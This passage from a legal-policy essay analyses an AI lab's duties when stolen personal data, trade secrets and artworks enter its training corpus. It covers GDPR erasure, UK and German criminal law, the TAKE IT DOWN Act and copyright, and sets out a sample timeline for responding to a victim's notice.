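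In the hypothetical case, the lab can find and erase many of the files in its corpus, so an order to do so seems likely. An order to erase the model would be much harder to justify, because the files are a tiny share of its training data. Erasing the model would be easier to justify if strangers could get home addresses out of it and the lab did nothing about it.

Dana can ask for erasure herself, but a regulator can also order it without a request, which matters because most people in the archive don't know that an artist's account exposed them. *Opinion 28/2024* also applies to companies that build products on another developer's model. They should check, for instance, whether the model's training data came from a personal data breach, as thoroughly as the risk requires. The lab may also have to tell these companies about an erasure. If the model's weights are downloadable, these notices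 may be the main way to get anyone to stop using the old version.

A lab's duties under the GDPR depend largely on whether the model still contains personal data. If the lab can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. A message posted once may have left too little in the weights to identify anyone. But the lab must prove that the model is anonymous, and a failed attempt to extract the message is weak evidence of that.

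The closest thing to a general ban is a provision in Italy's data protection code, mentioned in a footnote to the opinion, that nobody may use personal data processed in violation of the rules. This clearly covers another training run on the stolen messages. As in trade secret law, it is uncertain whether it also covers a model already trained on them.

The EDPB suggests safeguards that leave developers some discretion. One is to let people report that a model has memorized their data and explain how to reproduce the problem, so that the developer can try unlearning techniques. Another is to wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it. A few months would give the victims of a leak time to report it before training starts.

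### Filters and the right to erasure

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked for evidence on how people could exercise their rights over generative AI, and received 28 responses from organizations. According to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, developers and industry groups mostly argued that retraining a model to erase personal data would be impractical or technically infeasible, and that output filters should handle erasure requests. Civil society groups replied that developers must retrain models that don't comply with the law.

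The ICO concluded that filters may not be enough, because the data stays in the model. Organizations must be able to act on requests about the training data, and about the model itself if it contains personal data. The right to erasure has exceptions, so a lab can refuse if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data, though that would be hard to argue for Dana's stolen address.

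The developers' objection is sound on cost, but it doesn't justify keeping the files in the corpus, where deleting them costs little. It is also weaker for a breach affecting thousands of people than for a single request. The ICO said the industry had given it no clear and verifiable evidence about practical measures, and that comments on machine unlearning were mostly theoretical. It did not name a method that would work, so British law may require labs to do something that nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

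Guidance issued in February 2025 by France's regulator, the CNIL, is more flexible. It also applies people's rights to models that contain personal data, but accepts sufficiently robust filters where retraining would be disproportionate. Dana's complaint could therefore end with a filter in France but lead to a dispute over the model's weights in Britain.

### When keeping or receiving the files is a crime

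Section 202d of Germany's criminal code specifically covers trade in stolen data. In the English translation published by juris, a German legal database operator, it applies to anyone who procures data that another person obtained by an unlawful act, passes it on, or gives others access to it. The data must not be "generally accessible," and the recipient must act to enrich or harm somebody. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or less if the original crime carries a lower maximum.

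Singelnstein (2016), in *Ausufernd und fehlplatziert*, explains that the recipient doesn't have to be certain that the data was obtained through a crime. It is enough to consider this possible and accept that possibility. The original crime can be coercion as well as theft, so the offense also covers coerced data.

A lab that crawled a public repost would probably not be guilty. It did not know of the theft when it procured the files, and the listed acts do not include keeping them afterward. The meaning of "generally accessible" is also open to dispute. Singelnstein describes such data as available from generally accessible, reliable sources, and an anonymous leak site may not be reliable. But *Ausarbeitung 202d*, a German university handout, adds that the recipient must cooperate with the thief, so knowing about the theft isn't enough. If that is right, the offense covers a lab that buys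 an archive from a gang, but hardly any other lab.

Singelnstein criticizes the offense for treating data like stolen goods. The victim of a data theft usually still has the data, and the harm comes from others learning what is in it. Yet the offense applies regardless of what the data contains. In one of his examples, someone finds a lost USB stick with a recipe for apple cake and sells it to a baker for five euros.

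The nearest US offense is theft of trade secrets, which is in WIPO's *United States Code, Title 18, Part I, Chapter 90*. It covers knowingly receiving or possessing a stolen trade secret, but prosecutors must also prove that the accused intended to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Another federal law punishes knowingly receiving or possessing property obtained through extortion. It might apply to coerced pictures, though it is doubtful whether a digital copy counts as property under that law.

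Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 comes closer to imposing a duty to delete. A person who has obtained personal data commits an offense by knowingly or recklessly keeping it without the consent of whoever controlled it when it was obtained. In the hypothetical case, that controller is the commission site, so a lab that ignored the site's notice would run a real risk of committing the offense. The penalty is a fine, and there are defenses, including one for keeping data to prevent or detect crime. The offense concerns the files, and applying it to a model's weights would be a considerable stretch.

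### Intimate images

The law treats coerced pictures differently depending on the victim's age. In the United States, knowingly possessing child sexual abuse material is a serious crime. Online service providers have no duty to search for it, but when they learn of apparent material, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible and preserve what they reported for a year.

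The law isn't entirely clear on whether the reporting duty covers files a lab scraped for itself or only files on a service it runs for customers. But Amazon has reported such files found in AI training data, and reporting is far safer than deciding that the duty doesn't apply. The lab also can't use its ordinary tests on the model, because employees who tried to extract the picture could create illegal material themselves. It should get legal advice and involve the authorities before testing anything.

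For adults, the main new US law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* divides it into criminal bans on publishing intimate images and duties for online platforms. The platform duties took effect on May 19, 2026. According to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), platforms must remove an intimate image shared without consent, whether real or AI-generated, and any known identical copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request.

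The TAKE IT DOWN Act probably doesn't cover a private training corpus. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a law firm's alert, quotes the definition of a covered platform, which begins with services that primarily provide a forum for user content. A lab's storage servers are not a forum, and copying a picture into a corpus doesn't publish it. FTC guidance for businesses discusses posts, messages, comments and livestreams but not training data. The Act might cover a website where users share datasets, or a social app run by an AI company, but removing a picture from the app would not remove it from a corpus the company had already built.

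The Act can still help indirectly. If the website that reposted a coerced picture removes it within 48 hours, fewer crawlers will find it. The FTC also encourages platforms to share hashes of removed pictures with StopNCII.org, a service for adult victims, or with a similar one for minors. A lab that could check its corpus against these hashes would find coerced pictures without asking victims to send them again. The Act doesn't require labs to do this, but a platform that breaks the removal rules faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

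German law may go further in one respect. Section 201a of the criminal code punishes anyone who "uses" certain intimate pictures taken without authorization, for example through a hacked webcam. Training on such a picture after receiving notice could arguably count as use. It is less clear whether the section covers a picture a blackmailed victim took herself.

### Copyright and public summaries

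Under US copyright law, telling a lab that a work was stolen affects how much the lab may owe more than whether it is liable. Copying a drawing without permission can be infringement even if the lab didn't know it was stolen, so the main question is whether training is fair use. For works registered in time, a court can usually award between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Few artists register private commissions, and the rest must prove their losses or the lab's profits.

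The takedown notice procedure applies to companies that store material for their users, such as the website with the repost, but not to a lab's own corpus. A notice to the lab can still be evidence of willfulness if the lab trains on the drawings again.

The EU allows commercial text and data mining only if the developer has lawful access to the works and the owner has not opted out. A crawler can visit an open website without breaking in, but the thief had no right to publish the drawings there. Once the lab knows this, its access is harder to call lawful.

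The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives the artists a way to complain. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to name a contact for rightsholders and to handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless the complaints are plainly unfounded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, and a signatory could handle a complaint diligently without changing the model.

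Disclosure laws are of little use for finding a particular leak, because neither the EU's nor California's gives victims a list of files to search. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the official template asks for the most heavily scraped websites, generally the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content. A small site with one stolen archive could easily be missing from that list. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a general description of the datasets, including whether they contain personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

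### What labs offer on request

The labs designed their request forms mostly for people who had already seen their data in a chatbot's answer. On forms from 2023, OpenAI asked for the prompts that had produced the personal data, and Meta asked for evidence from the chatbot's answers. Dana would have trouble supplying this, because the model might output her address only in response to a prompt that contains most of the original message, which she may not have.

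OpenAI also introduced a form in 2023 for artists who wanted their pictures left out of future training. It required a copy of each picture and did not promise any change to existing models. Excluding ten thousand stolen drawings would require sending all of them to another company. A form that accepted hashes would avoid this.

Ten developers have since promised the ICO that they will improve their procedures. The artists would get more help from an incident team that can accept a list of hashes, search all of a lab's datasets and take responsibility for the released model than from a form designed for one person's request about one chatbot answer.

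### A notice on March 1

Suppose an American lab with customers in Europe receives the artists' notice on March 1. Dana, who lives in Germany, has sent an erasure request with it. None of the files depicts sexual abuse or contains intimate pictures. The only legal deadline below is the one-month limit on answering Dana. The other dates are a reasonable plan.

1. March 1: The lab records the notice and gives it to one team. Dealing with Dana's request is required. Her letter doesn't count as a request from the other clients, but the lab now has reason to know that their messages are stolen too.

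2. March 2 to 4: The team checks the claim. It asks for hashes, the address of the repost and any public record of the breach, and compares the hashes with its own corpus. It doesn't download the leak or email samples around the company. The check itself is mostly voluntary, though a lab may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts. Avoiding further copies is partly required, because passing on private files can create new violations.

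3. March 5: The team saves the matching files, crawl logs and training records in an encrypted store that very few people can open. This is required in the United States if the lab can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and otherwise arguable.

4. March 6: It quarantines the files so that no training job or employee outside the team can use them. For personal data and trade secrets, this is in effect required, since the lab would otherwise continue to use them with knowledge of the theft. It is arguable for the drawings, where the lab may claim fair use. If a training run is already under way, the lab can take the files out of the remaining batches, but whether it must restart the run is also arguable.

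5. March 10: It tests whether the released model has memorized the messages, using the model's own probabilities and similar messages for comparison. This is arguable. The ICO's rule for models applies only to those that contain personal data, but a lab that never looks can't credibly say that its model contains none.

6. March 15: If the test finds something, the lab adds an output filter. A filter is arguable as a response to Dana's request and voluntary for most of the drawings. The regulators disagree on whether it can be enough.

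7. March 20: The lab puts the hashes and the website on a blocklist for every future crawl and purchase. Leaving out the personal data and trade secrets is required, while leaving out the drawings is arguable. Searching for paraphrases and cropped copies as well is largely voluntary, though a lab that knows of specific copies can't ignore them.

8. By April 1: The lab answers Dana. This is required, although it can take up to two more months for a complex request if it tells her why within the first month. Answering the artists' copyright complaint is a commitment if the lab signed the EU code, and otherwise voluntary.

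The reply should state separately what the lab did about the corpus, the outputs, the current weights and the next model. "We have deleted your data" would be misleading if the lab had only cleaned the corpus. If the test found that the model could give out Dana's address, the lab should tell her and say whether it plans to correct or replace the model.

Changing the weights has no date here because it is the step most open to argument. If the model gives out home addresses and a targeted correction is feasible, a European regulator could reasonably expect one. If the test finds nothing, retraining the whole model for one leak would be hard to justify, and a correction could even reveal what the lab removed. The lab would do better to leave the files out of its next model and set a date for withdrawing the current one.

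### False claims

A policy of deleting whatever anyone calls stolen would be easy to abuse. A company could report a critic's article as a leak, or an artist could claim a rival's drawings as their own. Extortionists could attach stolen files to a deletion notice, which would put the files on the lab's computers and partly carry out their threat to submit them.

The law penalizes false claims only in some situations. In trade secret cases, a US court can make someone who sues in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees, and EU courts can penalize plainly unfounded claims brought in bad faith. Both rules apply only after someone sues. A request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act needs a signature, contact information and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent to publication, according to Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*. Germany punishes knowingly false accusations made publicly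 or to the authorities, but a private letter to a lab would not normally count.

Quarantining the files is a better first response to a claim than waiting for a court order. It costs the lab almost nothing, and the lab can restore the files if the claim turns out to be false. Requiring a court order first would prevent most abuse, but victims would have to wait while the lab trained its next model. The lab should ask for stronger evidence before it deletes its last copy or changes a released model.

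Hashes don't prove who owns a file, because anyone who downloads the leak can compute them. The lab could check whether the site's owner confirms the breach, or ask an artist for something the thieves are unlikely to have, such as earlier sketches or the layered working file. It can ask for less proof when the data is private messages. If a message contains a home address and nobody can explain why it was public, the lab has good reason to leave it out, no matter who sent the notice.

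### Deleting the files and keeping the evidence

Victims may want every copy deleted immediately, but the crawl logs and matching files may be the only proof that the lab trained on their data. Without them, artists suing the lab could lose their case and the police could lose a lead to the thieves. Keeping everything indefinitely, however, leaves a second archive that other thieves could steal.

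The GDPR allows for this conflict. The right to erasure doesn't apply to data that someone needs for legal claims, and a person can ask a company to restrict the use of data instead of erasing it. Dana could therefore have the lab keep her messages only as evidence until the dispute ends. The exception covers only what the claim requires, so it wouldn't let the lab keep the messages in its training pipeline.

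In many cases, the lab can preserve less than the full files. If an artist still has the original drawing, the lab may need to keep only a hash, the source address, the download date and a list of the training runs that used it. Messages are harder, because a court may need the text to judge whether the model reproduced it. An outside custodian could hold the messages, with a fixed date for deciding whether to destroy them.

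The old model is also evidence, because nobody can test what it had memorized once the lab destroys its weights. But keeping the weights means keeping whatever they contain of Dana's address. While a lawsuit is pending, the best compromise is probably a sealed copy that only a court-appointed expert can run, and the lab should tell Dana that it exists.
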